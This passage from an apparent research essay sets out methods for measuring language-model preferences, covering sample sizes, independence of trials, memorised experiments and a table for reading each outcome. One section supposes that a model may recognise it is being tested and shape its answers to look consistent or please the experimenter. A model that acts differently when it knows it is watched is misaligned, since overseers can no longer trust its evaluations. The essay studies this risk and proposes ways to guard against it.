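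The saved records also help distinguish a mixture of rankings from a cycle. Each record can stand in for one of Birnbaum's short sessions, in which he assumed that real preferences stay fixed. If copies started from the same record answer the same question differently, the difference must come from random sampling. A researcher who asks enough copies can estimate how often that record leads to each choice. If every record produces a ranking but the rankings differ, the mixture model is right. If the same cycle appears within individual records, the mixture model can't explain it as a change of ranking between runs.

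This works less well for a model that reasons before it answers. Its written reasoning might settle on different rankings in different copies, so even a single record could contain a mixture. The mixture inequality would still apply. The experimenter could also ask about all three pairs in one conversation, but the model could then see its earlier answers and try to stay consistent with them.

Changing the conversation history is only loosely like making an animal hungry. A hungry starling lacks food, but a model that has done 20 tedious tasks doesn't necessarily lack anything. A shift in the model's choices after those tasks would show that they depend on the conversation history, but not that the model had become tired or bored.

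### How many trials it takes

Suppose a model chooses A over B 60% of the time, and we want an 80% chance of detecting that this isn't 50%, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The number of independent trials needed is

n = ((1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.49) / 0.10)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The standard deviation of a single choice is 0.50 if the true rate is 50% and 0.49 if it is 60%. The 0.10 is the difference to detect. With 194 trials, the model has to choose A at least 111 times for the result to be significant. Using 198 trials would be convenient because they divide evenly among the two orders of a pair or the six orders of a triple.

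Comparing two conditions takes more trials than testing one. An experimenter needs about 388 independent trials per condition to distinguish a 60% rate after one history from a 50% rate after another. Using the same saved records in both conditions can reduce this number, because differences between records then partly cancel out.

The trials have to be independent, and 194 repeats of one prompt are not. At temperature 0, all the answers should be the same, so they amount to one observation. At higher temperatures, repeats give a precise estimate for that prompt alone. If a model chooses A 90% of the time under half of all reasonable wordings and 10% of the time under the other half, its average rate is 50%, but 194 repeats of one wording would suggest a strong preference for or against A.

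Spreading the answers over more wordings makes the estimated average more precise. With 20 wordings drawn at random and ten answers to each, the 200 answers would estimate the average about as precisely as 30 independent answers. Collecting 100 answers per wording would raise that to only about 31, whereas 200 wordings with one answer each would give 200 independent answers.

Ge and colleagues found that asking each question 50 times instead of ten made little difference to their results. This suggests that random variation in the answers probably wasn't a serious problem, but all their questions came from three basic pairs of gambles, and more repeats can't show whether a fourth pair would give the same result. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* handled this better by averaging the results for each of its 30 items before testing for a difference, which treated the items, not the answers,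 as independent observations.

### Memorised experiments and awareness of testing

A language model's training data may include descriptions of the experiment. Tversky's gambles and the decoy effect appear in many books and articles, so a model could reproduce a published result or avoid a well-known mistake without showing how it chooses in general. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that several models learned faster than people in the Iowa Gambling Task, a standard psychological test with good and bad decks of cards. A model trained on descriptions of the test could favor certain decks from the start, so fast learning would be better evidence if the payoffs and names were new.

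Ge and colleagues reduced this risk by writing gambles that resembled the classic ones without copying them. An experimenter could also compare an original problem with several new ones that have the same structure. If a model's preferences form a cycle only in the original, or in all the problems except the original, memory is the likely explanation.

Even with new materials, a model can recognise that it is being tested. It might then try to look consistent, or choose what it thinks the experimenter wants. Tagliabue and Dung's measure is valid only if a model's choices reflect its preferences and not a habit of pleasing people or a safeguard added by its developer, and they list this condition among their assumptions. Random names such as "f4tjo5" prevent associations with words, but they may make the test easier to recognise because they look artificial.

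Starting each choice from a fresh copy of the model makes it harder for the model to make its answers agree, because no copy sees the full set of questions. The experimenter could also put the same choices into ordinary work, for instance by letting an agent decide which of two waiting jobs to do next. If the rankings from the test and from ordinary work match, awareness of testing probably isn't producing them. If they differ, the test results don't carry over to ordinary work, but the experimenter still doesn't know which ranking is more typical of the model.

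Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a model. Voudouris and colleagues point out that language models have seemed worse at arithmetic than they are because of how they split long numbers into tokens. A model that confuses payoffs of 1,100 and 1,010 may have no trouble with 11 and 10, so researchers should check what the model has learned before claiming that its preferences are inconsistent.

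### What replaces fitness

Biologists can judge an animal's choices by their expected effect on fitness. Kacelnik and colleagues point out that researchers predict this effect without using the choices themselves. Natural selection hasn't shaped AI systems as it has animals, so an experiment on an AI system needs a different standard for judging choices.

One candidate is the reward used in training. In an early example, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues trained 12 agents to collect reward from two patches in a simulated world (*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, 2022). Each step in a patch yielded about 1% less reward than the last, and a patch returned to its full value when the agent moved to it from the other one. To collect the most reward, an agent should leave when the reward from its patch falls below the average rate for the whole environment, including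 travel time. The agents stayed longer when the patches were further apart, as animals do, but they left an average of 15.8 steps too late.

Whether this was a mistake depends on the standard. The agents looked impatient by the biologist's measure, but their training method counted later rewards for less than immediate ones, which makes staying more attractive. When Wispinski and colleagues allowed for this discounting, the agents' behaviour was close to the best possible.

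This standard is harder to apply to a language model. Its developer trains it first to predict text and then on many kinds of feedback, which may favour different choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* reports that models tend to avoid longer versions of tedious tasks, although training often rewards them for doing them. We therefore can't work out from the training objective alone what a model should prefer.

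An instruction can supply a standard for judging a model's choices on a particular task. The slot-machine prompts instructed the models to win as much money as possible, so choosing $18 over $21 was an error whatever the models preferred. If a model is free to choose its task, no such standard exists, so an experiment can test only whether its choices are consistent.

This also limits how we can explain a cycle. A biologist may suggest that a rule that causes cycles in the laboratory works well in the wild. To make the same argument about a language model, researchers would need evidence that training rewarded the rule. If they have access to copies of the model saved at different stages of training, they could look for this evidence by checking when the cycle first appears and whether further training on particular tasks strengthens it.

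### What each outcome would imply

The readings below assume that the model has passed the check on learning and that the experiment had enough independent trials.

| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| The choice follows the position when the options swap places | Position bias, which may hide a preference or fill in for a missing one |
| The ranking changes with the sources' names | The model is choosing partly by what the names suggest |
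| Every pair is close to 50:50 within each order, wording and record | Indifference, or differences too small to detect |
| The model picks 3 over 8 after learning in fixed pairs, but 8 over 3 after balanced learning | It stores relative value, and its preferences may still be transitive |
| Each wording gives a transitive ranking, but the rankings differ | Dependence on context, which a cycle in the pooled data would misrepresent |
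| The ranking changes only when the conversation history changes | The counterpart of an effect of hunger, with consistent choices within each history |
| Pooled choices form a cycle, but each saved record gives a transitive ranking | A mixture of rankings |
| The same cycle appears within single records, in both orders and in new wordings | A cyclic preference, if the model answers without reasoning first |
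| The decoy changes the odds between two options, but neither gains share | The constant-ratio rule fails, perhaps only because the decoy takes choices from the option it resembles |
| The decoy raises another option's share while the history stays fixed | Regularity fails, because the menu changed either the options' values or what the model inferred about them |
| One ranking and one noise model fit every condition | Stable preferences among these options, which may still be bad ones |
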